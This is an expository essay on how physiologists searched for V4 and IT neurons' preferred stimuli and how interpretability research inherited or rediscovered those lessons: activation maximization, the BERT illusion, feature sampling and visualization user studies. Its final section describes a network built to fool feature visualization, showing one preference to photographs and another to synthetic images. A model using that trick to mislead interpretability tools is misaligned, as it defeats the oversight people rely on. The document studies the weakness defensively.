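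The older shape families could not have produced the picture that this neuron favoured. Pasupathy and Connor's shapes and the outlines made from waves had plain interiors, and Yamane's solids had one colour each and no markings. Any of them might have shown that the neuron preferred a rounded form at a certain position, but none could have combined that form with a pink region and dark spots. Photographs and Tanaka's models could include such combinations, but an experimenter couldn't adjust all their features freely.

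Ponce and colleagues also looked for natural images that resembled the evolved ones. For one neuron, the search had produced a pink shape containing two dark circles with a dark vertical line between them. Out of 100,300 photographs, the nine closest matches were of cats, dogs and monkeys. The neuron had already responded best to monkeys, dogs and people in a separate set of images. An evolved image can therefore help predict which other images will excite a neuron, as a tuning function does, but similarity to that image doesn't show which of its features matter.

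### Mapping the slopes around the peak

Experimenters can also train a network to predict a neuron's responses, which gives them a gradient to follow. In 2019, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo fitted a deep network to recordings from V4 and used its gradients to design images. When they showed these images to the monkeys, many V4 sites responded more strongly than they had to natural images. They also tried the harder task of activating one site while keeping the others quiet, and partly succeeded.

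Success in the animal shows that the model had learned something true about images outside its training set, but not that it explains the neuron's responses correctly, since two models could produce the same effective picture through different computations.

In 2022, Binxu Wang and Carlos Ponce measured tuning functions starting from evolved images. They moved away from each peak in the generator's space and recorded how the neuron's response fell. The curves were smooth and bell-shaped in V1, V4 and IT, but differed systematically between areas. Wang and Ponce suggested that neurons signal how far an image is from a preferred prototype, and that traditional tuning curves are slices through a larger landscape of responses.

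This could help explain the ramps that Freiwald and colleagues found with cartoon faces. If the peak lies outside the tested range, the stimuli cover only one side of the bell, and the response rises from one end of the range to the other. But if the search has found a local peak, the response must fall somewhat around the evolved image. How smoothly it falls, and how far the fall extends, is more informative. Distances also depend on the generator, since two pictures that are close in one network's space may be far apart in another's.

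### Searching a million photographs, including the worst

Researchers have recently used such predictive models to study what suppresses V4 neurons as well as what excites them. They recorded 453 V1 neurons and 394 V4 neurons while monkeys looked at photographs, then built a "digital twin" of each neuron. Each twin combines features computed by a large vision network, using weights fitted to that neuron. They used the twins to estimate the neurons' responses to 1.2 million photographs.

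For each neuron, the researchers ranked the photographs by predicted response. They also started from noise and followed the model's gradient up to make the most exciting image, or down to make the least exciting one. They repeated this from different random starts to get several versions to compare.

The researchers looked at 168 V4 neurons whose responses were spread over many images. For each neuron, the most effective photographs resembled one another more than chance would predict, and so did the least effective ones. The researchers proposed that many such neurons are excited by one combination of features and suppressed by another, so that the firing rate reflects how similar an image is to both. Other neurons responded strongly to a few images and stayed nearly silent for the rest.

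Neurons with a very low background rate reveal little in this kind of search, because suppressive and irrelevant images both leave them silent. The difference is visible in a neuron that fires steadily. Suppose it fires at 15 spikes per second with a blank screen, at 40 for a concave curve and at 3 for a dotted texture. A search for the maximum would find the curve but give no sign that dots matter, even though adding them to the curve might greatly reduce the response. The fire extinguisher had revealed this kind of suppression in IT.

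The recordings support the models' rankings, though less directly for extreme images. The researchers compared the models' predictions with neural responses to 75 photographs that had not been used in training. The photographs predicted to be best and worst tended to rank near the top and bottom for the neurons too. For the synthetic images, and for the extremes among about 200,000 computer-rendered scenes, they checked the predictions with separately trained models, which for V4 also meant a model with a different design. Agreement between two models is useful evidence, but it can't replace showing the images to the neuron, because both models may make the same mistake.

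### Preferences that come from the network

The image space of Ponce and colleagues' generator is vast but necessarily biased, although they described it as "vast, unbiased, and diverse". A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 brightness values, while the generator's input code has only 4,096 numbers. The generator can therefore produce only a small fraction of all possible pictures, and which ones it can produce depends on its training. It had learned to reconstruct photographs from the internal activity of AlexNet, a network trained to sort photographs into categories. Features that were common in those photographs and useful for sorting them are probably easier for it to draw.

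The search for matching photographs shared this bias, because Ponce and colleagues measured similarity using the same layer of AlexNet. They checked that the least similar photographs did not also show animals, which makes it less likely that the matches reflected only the large number of animals in the collection. But the check doesn't show that images with similar activations in AlexNet also produce similar responses in the neuron. Repeating the search with a generator trained on different images would help separate the neuron's preferences from the network's.

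A predictive model also limits which neurons a study describes. The digital-twin researchers analysed only neurons whose predicted responses correlated above 0.4 with their average actual responses. This kept 443 of 453 neurons in V1 but only 205 of 394 in V4, so the conclusions leave out nearly half of the V4 neurons recorded. Some of those may have been too noisy to predict, but others may have responded to features that the network didn't represent well.

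When experimenters evolve images using a neuron's responses, the generator limits which images they can show, but every response comes from the neuron. When they use a model to search a million photographs, the responses are the model's predictions. If brown fur and rounded outlines nearly always occur together in the training photographs, the recordings may not reveal which one drives the neuron. The model's predictions will still depend on one of them, or some mixture, and a search for the image with the highest predicted response will exaggerate that dependence.

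One group tried to reduce this dependence by fitting 18 models to each V4 neuron, with different designs but about equal accuracy, and comparing their preferred images. A feature that appears in only one model's preferred image probably comes from that model, while one that appears in all 18 is a better candidate for something the neuron responds to. However, the networks behind the models had all learned from the same collection of photographs, so even a feature common to all 18 might not be one the neuron responds to.

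## When could an experimenter stop, and how far could the best response be trusted?

Trial and error can't establish that no better image exists, so physiologists searching for the preferred stimulus of a V4 or IT neuron stopped for other reasons, which depended on the method.

| Method | The experimenter stopped when | What remained unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus reduction | Every simplification tried had lowered the response | Whether an untried simplification or another starting picture would have done better |
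| Fixed set of shapes | The monkey had seen every shape a set number of times | How the cell responds to anything outside the set |
| Evolutionary search | The planned generations were over, or the recording failed | Whether the next generation would have contained a better shape |

An experimenter can finish testing only with a fixed set of stimuli. Pasupathy and Connor planned five rounds for each cell, but stopped after four for nine of their 109 main cells and after three for another nine. Each round contained every shape once, so stopping early made the averages less precise without favouring any shape.

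In an evolutionary search, the number of generations mostly reflects the time available. Yamane and colleagues usually ran eight to ten generations, but they included any neuron tested with at least 300 shapes, which takes six generations. A plateau in the responses is weak evidence of convergence, because in their experiment the responses sometimes rose in jumps. Suppose one altered shape in a hundred would drive the cell harder than the best so far. A generation with 40 altered shapes then has a 67 per cent chance of containing no improvement, and three generations in a row have a 30 per cent chance, so the search could easily look finished when better shapes were still within reach.

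### Why the best response is usually too high

Suppose a neuron has no preference among 50 shapes and fires an average of 20 spikes per second for each. An experimenter shows each shape five times for 750 milliseconds, as in Yamane's experiment. That gives 3.75 seconds of firing per shape, or 75 spikes on average.

If the noise is Poisson, meaning that the variance of a spike count equals its mean, the standard deviation of the total is √75, or about 8.7 spikes. Dividing by 3.75 seconds gives a standard error of 2.3 spikes per second. The 50 averages will therefore scatter around 20, and the highest of them will on average be about 2.25 standard errors above it:

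20 + 2.25 × 2.3 ≈ 25 spikes per second.

If a cell responds equally to 500 shapes, the highest average will be about 27 spikes per second, or 3.04 standard errors above the true rate. The experimenter would report a preferred shape that seemed to drive the cell a third harder than the average shape.

| Number of shapes | Expected best average, 5 showings each | Expected best average, 20 showings each |
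|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25.2 | 22.6 |
| 500 | 27.0 | 23.5 |

More showings reduce the error, but showing 500 shapes twenty times each at one per second would take nearly three hours.

Real neurons can be noisier than this. Pasupathy and Connor's example V4 cell had a standard error of 7.0 for its most effective shape, whereas Poisson noise would have given about 4. The effect also distorts comparisons between stimulus sets of different sizes, because a larger set gives noise more chances to produce a high response. Kim and her colleagues therefore had to allow for the larger number of silhouettes when they compared each V4 neuron's best silhouette with its best texture.

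In practice, the shapes usually do differ in how well they drive the cell, and then part of the winner's lead is real. If the true rates follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ, and each average has a standard error of σ, the real part of the winner's lead over the mean is on average

τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Among random shapes with a τ of 10 spikes per second and a σ of 2.3, about 95 per cent of the lead is real. Late in a search, many of the shapes are close relatives, so τ might be only 2.3, and half the lead would then be luck. The ranking is therefore least reliable among the similar, highly effective shapes from which the experimenter would choose the best.

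Noise can also mislead an experimenter who is simplifying a picture step by step. Suppose a cell would respond equally to six successive simplifications, at 20 spikes per second, but the third happens to average 24. The experimenter now uses 24 as the response to match, so when the fourth averages 19, the experimenter rejects it and may report the third as the critical feature, although a simpler version would have driven the cell equally well.

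### Showing the winner again

The remedy is to show the winner again and count only the new responses. The experimenter chose it partly because noise happened to raise its responses in the first trials, but the noise in new trials is independent of that choice. In the example with 500 identical shapes, the winner's expected average falls from 27 to 20 in new trials. Pooling five old and five new showings would give 23.5, which is still too high.

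To find out whether the winning stimulus is better than the runners-up, an experimenter has to show them all again, mixed together in random order. If the experimenter then picks the highest of ten new averages, it will again be somewhat inflated, though less than the original one.

Yamane and colleagues did part of this in their control tests by showing a top, a middle and a bottom shape again. With the original depth cues, the difference in response between the top and bottom shapes was usually close to the neuron's maximum response in these tests. Luck therefore can't explain why the top shapes did so much better. But the tests didn't include the second- or third-ranked shape, so they don't establish that the top shape was the best of the 400 or 500.

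A response that is high by chance can also affect which shapes the experimenter tests next. In Yamane's search, old shapes stayed in the pool of possible ancestors, apparently with the responses already recorded, so a shape that had scored high once by chance would keep its rank. The search that Ponce and his colleagues ran with an image generator was less vulnerable because it showed the ten best pictures again in the next generation and dropped any that then drew weak responses.

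### A second search from new shapes

A stronger check is to run the whole search again from new random shapes, as Yamane and colleagues did "when recording time permitted". If the same features appear in both lineages, the first result probably wasn't an accident of the starting shapes. Parts of the shape that don't affect the cell can still differ between the two.

This worked well for the cell that preferred sharp points and indentations at the upper right. Its most effective shapes varied greatly overall, but that feature appeared in both lineages. OneNeuro Initiative's *Neuronal Shape Selectivity* includes a picture from the same laboratory of two such lineages after ten generations. In both, the effective shapes have a toothed configuration near the upper right.

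Yamane and colleagues also fitted a model to each run of their example cell and used it to predict the responses in the other run. The correlations were 0.67 and 0.63, so each model explained 40 to 45 per cent of the variance in responses to shapes that shared no ancestors with those it was fitted to. This is good evidence that the pattern came from the neuron rather than from one family of shapes. However, only 16 of the 95 reported cells were validated in this way, and that count leaves out any cells that failed the test, so it doesn't give a success rate.

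Two lineages can also agree when both have missed the best stimulus. Suppose only one search in ten reaches a cell's highest peak, while the others end at the same lower one. Two searches will then both miss the highest peak 81 per cent of the time and give matching results. Repeating the search also doesn't remove limits that every run shares, such as Yamane's restriction to closed solids.

When two lineages produce different winners, the cell might respond along a ridge, as Földiák's V1 cell did when the position of the stripes made no difference, or it might have two separate peaks. Shapes halfway between the winners could help distinguish these cases. If both winners and the intermediate shapes evoke 40 spikes per second, a ridge is likely. If the intermediate shapes evoke only 15, the winners probably lie on separate peaks.

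Any method that changes stimuli step by step can get stuck on a local peak. Reduction, for example, can reach the kind of dead end that Knoblich and Riesenhuber found in their model. DiMattina and Zhang argue that genetic algorithms are more likely to avoid local peaks because they begin with many stimuli spread across the space. They also note that physiologists lack systematic comparisons of the available methods on the same simulated problems. Their review cites one encouraging check from the auditory midbrain, where a genetic algorithm adjusted four properties of pulsating tones and its best sounds agreed with tuning measured by traditional methods. Such a comparison is feasible with only four properties, but experimenters have no equivalent way to check the best solid shape for an IT neuron.

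### What cross-validation tests

For the other 79 cells, the evidence came from cross-validation within a single run. Cross-validation guards against overfitting, which was a danger because Yamane and colleagues' simplest model had 13 adjustable parameters and their most complex had 45 to 47.

Shapes from a single run often share ancestors, however, so a hitchhiking feature may be common in both the fitting and test groups. A model that wrongly attributed part of the neuron's response to that feature could still predict responses to the test group well, but it would probably do worse on a second, independent run.

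Neither form of cross-validation tests whether a better stimulus exists. Suppose a cell fires at 30 spikes per second for a sharp point and at 80 for a sharp point with red stripes. If every shape in the experiment is plain, a model based on sharp points could predict all the responses perfectly, including those in a second lineage, and the experimenter would have no evidence that stripes matter.

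Fitting the model is another search, this time for the values that best match the responses, and it can also get stuck. Yamane and colleagues therefore ran the fitting program from an average of 93 starting points per neuron and kept the best fit. They could restart it as often as they liked because it used stored responses. A new search on the neuron would have taken another half-hour or more of recording.

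### A neuron that changes during the search

Slow changes in the neuron can make a search seem to have stopped improving. Suppose a shape in the second generation evokes 40 spikes per second, and a shape in the ninth would normally evoke 44. If all the cell's responses have fallen by 20 per cent by then, the later shape will evoke only about 35, and the experimenter will rank the worse shape first.

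Desimone and colleagues recognised this difficulty in their hand-controlled survey. The responsiveness of many IT cells varied over time, so they compared only stimuli that they had randomly mixed in the same block. This is easy with a fixed set of stimuli, but in an evolutionary search the last shapes don't exist when the search begins, so the experimenter can't mix them with the first. The first and last generations are usually at least half an hour apart.

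Showing a few reference images in every generation would reveal a general decline in the neuron's responses. It would not fully correct for adaptation, because the evolving shapes become so similar to one another that the neuron can adapt to them more than to the references. DiMattina and Zhang suggest mixing in random stimuli to reduce adaptation, though this leaves fewer trials for the search itself. The new random shapes in each of Yamane's generations may have reduced adaptation in this way.

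The experimenter can test for both problems at the end of the search by showing the best early and late shapes again in random order. If the late shapes still evoke stronger responses, the improvement was real. If an early shape now evokes a stronger response, the search may have continued in the wrong direction after the cell changed.

### Cells that the method could not drive

The decision to abandon a cell is also a stopping rule, and it affects what a study can conclude about an area.

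| Study | Cells at the start | Cells that supported the main account of tuning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desimone and colleagues | 151 sampled | 38 selective for a feature or object that the team could name | 25% |
| Pasupathy and Connor | 409 isolated | 109 tested with the full set of shapes | 27% |
| Yamane and colleagues | 250 tested with at least 300 shapes | 95 with an accepted model | 38% |

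The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the studies started counting cells at different stages. Yamane's 250, for example, don't include any cell that was lost or abandoned before it had been shown 300 shapes. Desimone's group also reported the cells whose responses it could not explain.

Excluding cells can greatly change an estimate of how common a property is. Suppose 60 of Yamane's 95 successfully modelled cells, or 63 per cent, were tuned to solid shape. The share among all 250 cells would be 24 per cent if none of the other 155 had this tuning, and 86 per cent if all of them did. Without assumptions about the excluded cells, the data would allow any share in that range.

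A failed model is little evidence that a cell lacks the property in question. *Adaptive Stimulus Design for Dynamic Recurrent Neural Network Models* (2019) points out that stimuli that evoke little response give unreliable estimates of a model's parameters. A cell with ordinary tuning might therefore fail the statistical test because the search never came close to the stimuli that drive it.

### Choosing stimuli for other purposes

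All these difficulties concern a search for the strongest response. DiMattina and Zhang describe a more general approach, in which the experimenter decides what the next response should help to establish and chooses the stimulus accordingly. At each step, a program picks

next x = argmax U(x),

where U(x) measures how useful stimulus x would be. If U is the expected firing rate, this is the familiar search for a preferred stimulus. Other choices of U can answer questions that the preferred stimulus can't.

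An experimenter can look for different stimuli that evoke the same response, such as 20 spikes per second. Together, these stimuli show how the neuron combines properties. If a cell's firing rate is x + y, where x and y are the strengths of two properties, then (20, 0), (10, 10) and (0, 20) all evoke 20 spikes per second and lie on a straight line. If the rate is (x² + y²)/20, the middle point moves to about (14, 14) and the points lie on a curve. Experimenters who used this method on locust hearing found elliptical curves, which fit a receptor that adds the energy of different tones. The search also has a clear target, because the experimenter can tell when a stimulus evokes about 20 spikes per second. But tracing the whole pattern becomes very difficult with more than two or three properties.

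An experimenter can also choose stimuli that help to estimate a model's parameters. Suppose a cell's response is v × g(wx), where x is the strength of one feature, v and w are unknown weights, and g squares its input up to 2 and then stays at 4. The response is 4x² for every x between 0 and 1 whether v = 1 and w = 2 or v = 4 and w = 1. An experimenter who stayed in that range couldn't tell the two models apart with any amount of data, and both would do equally well in cross-validation. But at x = 2, the first model predicts 4 and the second predicts 16. A program that searched for the most informative stimulus would choose something near x = 2.

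The experimenter can also choose stimuli to compare rival models. For two models with equal, bell-shaped noise, DiMattina and Zhang recommend the stimulus that maximises

[f₁(x) − f₂(x)]²,

the squared difference between their predictions. For example, a linear and a nonlinear model of a posterior IT cell might both predict 30 spikes per second for a shape with two particular pieces of outline, so showing that shape again would not help to decide between them. For one piece alone, they predict 15 and 0. A search for the strongest response would tend to move away from this stimulus, although it is the one that settles the question.

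DiMattina and Zhang tested the approach in a simulation where the true neuron added its inputs and the rival model multiplied them. After a first stage of estimating both models, a standard statistical criterion favoured the correct one only about half the time. After 500 more stimuli chosen to separate the models, it favoured the correct one in 24 of 25 runs. Using 500 random stimuli instead brought no improvement, and using 500 chosen to improve the parameter estimates helped only moderately. The simulation made the task easier by including the correct model as one of the two candidates. With a real neuron, both models could be wrong, and the procedure would identify only the better one.

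Adaptive methods are fastest when the stimuli vary in few ways and the experimenter can record many neurons at once. *A software platform for real-time and adaptive neuroscience experiments* (2025) describes an experiment that imaged neurons in fish while varying the angle shown to each eye. The program optimised the stimulus for one neuron at a time but updated its estimates for all of them after every response. It needed an average of 15 stimuli to find the peak tuning of a population of 300 neurons. Yamane's solids could vary in far more ways, and the experimenters recorded one neuron at a time, so they could not use one cell's responses to shorten the search for the next.

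## Which lessons about biased search reached interpretability?

Physiologists had to skip many of these checks for lack of recording time, but researchers who study artificial networks can run nearly all of them. Citations and wording give some evidence of whether these researchers learned about biased searches from physiologists. If a paper cites the earlier experiments and uses their methods, its authors borrowed the lesson. If they reach the same conclusion from their own data and cite no physiology, they probably rediscovered it, though they may have known the older work without citing it.

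### Borrowing the question

In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues described activation maximization as new, to the best of their knowledge. The method computes an image from scratch, which avoided the problems they saw in collecting the dataset images that activated a unit most. With a collection, a researcher would have to decide how many images to keep and how to combine them, and couldn't easily tell which part of each image mattered. Desimone's group had the same trouble with the hand and the brush.

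In one sentence, Erhan and colleagues mentioned neuroscientists' analysis of single neurons as another approach with limitations. Their references include two computational models of the visual cortex but no recordings from V4 or IT. Activation maximization then spread within machine learning. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) takes the method from Erhan, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) repeats Erhan's argument for searching beyond the dataset almost word for word.

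Some interpretability researchers borrowed from physiology both the question of which stimuli a neuron prefers and the vocabulary for asking it. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a 2019 survey by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, begins with Hubel and Wiesel's recordings from the cat and presents activation maximization as a way to synthesise preferred stimuli. Nguyen had already put "preferred inputs for neurons" in the title of a 2016 paper, and *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields* (2020) uses the physiologists' term.

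Interpretability researchers borrowed the question of what a neuron prefers, but much less of what physiologists had learned about answering it. The survey covers findings from edges in V1 to human neurons that respond to celebrities, but cites nothing by Gross, Tanaka or Connor. A reader would learn that neurons have preferred stimuli, but not that two careful experimenters could simplify the same picture and arrive at different features.

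Nguyen and colleagues used something like stimulus reduction. They searched for images that made a captioning network produce the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches without birds. They then erased the bird from a photograph of a bird on a branch and gave the edited photograph to the network, whose caption still mentioned a bird. Like Tanaka's simplifications, the test showed that a conspicuous part of the picture was not needed for the response. They cited no physiology for the test.

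### The same search in V4 and AlexNet

Physiologists themselves made the clearest transfer of a method. Srinath and colleagues ran nearly the same evolutionary search on AlexNet, the image-classifying network, as on V4 neurons. To choose a layer, they showed AlexNet the shapes that each V4 neuron had seen and looked for the unit whose activations correlated best with the neuron's responses. The best matches were in layer 3. They then worked through these steps for the layer's 384 units:

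1. Show solid and flat shapes in seven colours and choose the most effective colour.
2. Start two lineages of random solids, varying their size and position because nobody had mapped the unit's receptive field beforehand.
3. Breed new shapes for 20 generations, gradually replacing random shapes with altered descendants.
4. Show the five best shapes from each generation again in the same four solid and flat versions as in V4.

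The researchers tested each unit with 800 evolving solids, compared with 80 to 440 for a V4 neuron. They discarded three units that no starting shape activated and five that responded to too few shapes, leaving 376 (98 per cent). The selection of cells therefore mattered far less here than in most of the monkey experiments.

They measured each unit's preference for solid shape with an index,

SP = (S − F) / max(S, F),

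where S and F are the summed responses to the solid and flat versions of the same shapes. Equal responses give 0, and a unit that responds only to solids scores 1. The average in layer 3 was 0.15. At that value, flat shapes evoke 85 per cent of the response to solid ones. The distribution of scores closely resembled the one in V4, although AlexNet had learned only to sort photographs into categories.

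The AlexNet search also followed the physiologists' protocol, apart from a few listed changes, and so continued to use stimuli that evoked weak responses. In V4, the program had chosen 16 parents for each lineage's next generation, taking six from the top tenth of the response range, nine from the middle and one from the bottom tenth. Following AlexNet's gradient would probably have found images that evoked stronger responses, but the researchers would have had no equivalent search in V4 to compare with.

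The similarity is limited evidence that V4 and AlexNet work alike. Both searches used the same family of shapes, and every flat shape was the silhouette of an evolved solid. Two systems could also have the same distribution of one index for different reasons. Srinath and colleagues call the correspondence preliminary.

Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair are credited with showing that researchers can study artificial units in the same way as neurons. Their paper *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* (2018) tested AlexNet with simple shapes like those used in V4. The curvature tuning function fitted units well throughout the network, but units in the early layers often changed their preferences when a shape moved. Only the middle and deeper layers had many units that resembled the best V4 examples. Without the position test, the good fits would have been misleading. *Natural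 shape features facilitate object representation in cortical area V4* (Wube, Majaj and Oleskiw, 2026) continues this line of work by studying outlines in both V4 and artificial networks.

Interpretability researchers were slower to adopt measurable families of shapes. In 2019, Nguyen and colleagues listed changing the lighting or geometry of a computer-rendered scene as a promising direction for activation maximization. Yamane had done much of this for IT neurons 11 years earlier, using solid shapes. Nguyen and colleagues also wanted to find the strongest response, whereas Yamane had wanted to map how the response changed. The parametric approach therefore reached artificial networks mainly through physiologists.

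### One BERT unit, three interpretations

A survey can find only the preferences that its stimuli test. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found the same limit in a language model in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). BERT converts a sentence into 768 numbers, and they treated each number in the final layer as the activation of one neuron. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model and read the ten sentences in each collection that most activated a neuron.

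The Quora questions that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described events. In novels, they described people taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Each list alone would have suggested a clear interpretation. Across the four text collections they studied, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

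They also tested random directions, each a randomly weighted sum of all 768 numbers. Two people read each set of ten sentences without knowing how it had been selected.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both readers found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top sentences for one neuron | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) |
| Sentences drawn at random | 4 of 29 (14%) |

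A coherent list of top examples doesn't show that a neuron is a meaningful unit, since an arbitrary mixture of neurons produces an equally coherent list. BERT places similar sentences near each other in its 768-dimensional space, so the sentences furthest along any direction often come from the same cluster. The four collections of sentences also occupy different regions of that space, so each contains different clusters.

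Some of the patterns may have come from the readers. One reader found 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another found 40 patterns in 25 sets. Gross and colleagues added "for us" when they ranked cutouts by similarity to a monkey's hand, acknowledging that the ranking reflected their own perception. The patterns found here likewise reflect the readers' judgment.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. They cite no physiology, so they appear to have discovered this independently. Their random directions are a better control than the early surveys of IT had, because physiologists recording one cell at a time couldn't find the best stimulus for an arbitrary mixture of cells.

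### Making the images recognisable

A search through all possible pixels should have less bias than a search through photographs. In practice, it often produces fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but looks like nothing to a person. Researchers therefore add a penalty, called a regularizer, for images they consider unnatural:

x* = argmax [a(x) − R(x)]

Here a(x) is the unit's activation and R(x) is the penalty. Suppose a noise pattern activates a unit at 90 and has a penalty of 60, while a smooth picture of a pepper activates it at 50 and has a penalty of 5. Subtracting the penalties gives scores of 30 for the noise and 45 for the pepper, so the search returns the pepper, although the noise activated the unit much more.

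*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduces several regularizers to produce more recognisable images than earlier work had. Other regularizers penalise extreme brightness, blur the image at each step, or shift and rotate it during the search. They deliberately bias the search towards images that are easier to read, so a smooth picture is no evidence that the unit prefers smooth pictures.

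Even with these penalties, an image made for a "bell pepper" unit might contain several scattered pieces of pepper. Nguyen and colleagues suggest two explanations. The network may have learned only local features, such as shiny green skin, or a search that changes pixels separately may be bad at assembling a whole pepper. The picture alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

They had dealt with the scattered pieces by searching the input codes of an image-generating network, an approach that Ponce and colleagues later used on real neurons. The generator draws coherent objects, but they warn that using it makes it unclear whether a feature comes from the generator, the unit or both. To check this, they trained a classifier on photographs with the red, green and blue channels rearranged. Images synthesised for its units showed the altered colours, so the generator had not restored the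 normal ones. The check doesn't show whether the generator would reproduce an unfamiliar shape as faithfully.

This is the same problem physiologists had with gratings, silhouettes and solids. Nguyen and colleagues describe it in terms of image priors and cite no V4 or IT experiment, so they seem to have reached it through machine learning.

### More than one good image

Erhan's group repeated each search from nine random starting images. For handwritten digits and patches of photographs 12 pixels wide, most runs ended with roughly the same pattern, at similar activations. For patches 20 pixels wide, the runs no longer converged on a single optimum. The group suggested that the simpler images might have been the reason the method worked at all.

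Agreement between runs can also be misleading, as with two evolutionary lineages that both miss the highest peak. Nguyen and colleagues describe a unit that responded to both human and lion faces. A list of its nine best photographs might include only one kind, and searches from different random images often converge on similar results. Researchers have tried several ways to find the others:

- Group the training photographs by similarity and start a search from the average of each group. Nguyen's team called this multifaceted visualization.
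- Reward each new image for differing from an earlier one.
- Activate a second unit at the same time. Combining "bird" with "apron" produces a different bird from combining it with "candles".

Researchers using these methods have to decide how different the images should be and how to measure that difference. Even if a unit has only one preferred pattern, a reward for diversity will produce several pictures by varying details that don't matter or by accepting lower activations, so researchers have to compare the activations as well as the pictures.

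The best image for one unit may activate a neighbouring unit even more. Nguyen and colleagues found that images made for the "hartebeest" unit often activated the "impala" unit, because the two antelopes look alike. They recommend maximising a unit's activation relative to the rest of its layer. They cite a neuroscience textbook to support preferring selective stimuli, which makes this a small but documented borrowing from neuroscience.

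A larger one concerns the region around the optimum. *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances for Tiled Convolutional Neural Networks*, the companion page to a 2010 paper by Quoc Le and colleagues, extends a method that Pietro Berkes and Laurenz Wiskott had developed for describing receptive fields. After finding a unit's best image, a program measures how quickly the activation falls in different directions. For small changes of size d,

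activation ≈ peak − ½kd²,

where k measures how sharply the activation curves down in a given direction. If the peak is 10, a change of size 1 lowers the activation to 9.9 in a direction with k = 0.2, but to 6 in a direction with k = 8. The flat directions are ridges like the one Földiák found in V1, and the steep ones show what the unit is sensitive to.

One unit's best image was a patch of stripes. Its activation changed little when the stripes moved, turned or changed size, but fell most when their edges rotated in opposite directions, so that they were no longer parallel. Some untrained units, whose weights were random, also preferred stripes, but the image changes that barely affected their activation showed no clear pattern. An untrained unit could therefore look like a trained one if judged only by its best image.

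### Looking at weaker activations

Freiwald and Yamane had argued that a neuron's best stimulus leaves out most of what its responses can reveal. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) similarly warn that synthetic images may miss features that evoke only 70 per cent of the maximum activation. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) add that knowing a function's extremes is generally not enough to describe it, a mathematical point they make without appealing to V4 or IT.

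Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that a neuron's weaker activations can also be informative. For each BERT neuron, they sorted the sentences in a collection by activation, divided them into five equal groups and counted how often each of 915 common tokens (words or pieces of words) appeared in each group. Five counts in random order would rise or fall steadily in only 2 of the 5! = 120 possible orders, or 1.7 per cent of the time. Within a single collection, the counts rose or fell steadily for 23 to 30 per cent of the neuron–token pairs.

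Only about 1.6 per cent of pairs rose in all four collections or fell in all four, but that is still roughly 11,000 of the 702,720 pairs. If the orders were random, about one pair in a hundred million would do so. Some neurons thus had a stable relationship with particular words, even though the top ten sentences suggested something different in each collection.

Sampling across the range became important for sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into many simpler components called features. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic showed text from several bands of each feature's activation range alongside the strongest examples. Bands are necessary because weak activations are usually much more common than strong ones. If a feature is active in 10,000 passages, with 9,000 in the lowest fifth of its range and 10 in the highest, a random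 sample of 50 would probably include none from the highest fifth. Taking ten passages from each fifth would cover the whole range.

If the passages that activate a feature most strongly all concern legal contracts, but those that activate it moderately concern promises of any kind, "legal contracts" is too narrow a label. Sampling by band also overrepresents strong activations, which are rare but fill a fifth of the sample. To estimate what the feature usually responds to, a researcher has to weight each band by its frequency, much as Srinath and colleagues corrected for uneven sampling of shapes.

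### Do synthetic images help people?

Borowski and Zimmermann's group ran two experiments on Inception V1, a network that classifies photographs, to test whether people could use a unit's preferred images to predict its behaviour. In the 2020 study, participants saw reference images that activated a unit either very strongly or very weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly.

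In the 2021 study, participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated the unit. Each copy had a different part covered by a plain square in that part's average colour. One square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. This tests whether they know which part of the picture matters to the unit, which is what stimulus reduction tries to find.

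| Reference images | Correct choice between two photographs (2020) | Correct choice between two covered copies (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Close to 50% | 60% |
| Synthetic | 82% | 68% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent in both tasks. The synthetic images helped, but photographs helped more in the 2020 task and about as much in the 2021 one. This counts against an important argument for synthesis, which is that photographs contain accidental combinations, such as a dog's eyes with the rest of its face, while a synthetic image isolates the part that drives the unit. If synthetic images did this in a way people could use, they should have had a clear advantage when people had to judge which part mattered.

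The 2020 comparison somewhat favoured photographs, because the questions were also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network handles natural images. They also used photographs from the extremes of each unit's activation range, so the accuracies are little evidence of how well people would do with moderate activations.

The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte had questioned whether the attractive visualizations in publications were typical of a network's units. Borowski and colleagues checked for this bias, which physiologists would recognise, by comparing hand-picked units with randomly chosen ones. They found no significant difference in people's accuracy. In a second experiment, people did better when they saw weakly activating images as well as strongly activating ones, and better with nine examples of each than with one.

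### A feather unit that seems to prefer donuts

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a synthetic image can give a completely false picture of how a unit responds to photographs. They built a unit that received signals from two others, one that responded to feathers and one that responded to donuts. They also added a small classifier that distinguished photographs from synthetic images and controlled which signal got through.

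| Input | Signal that gets through | Apparent preference of the new unit |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Feather unit | Feathers |
| Image during activation maximization | Donut unit | Donuts |

The search starts from noise, so the classifier recognises the image as synthetic from the beginning, and the gradient leads to a picture of a donut. When the researchers modified every unit in the last layer of Inception V1 this way, the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

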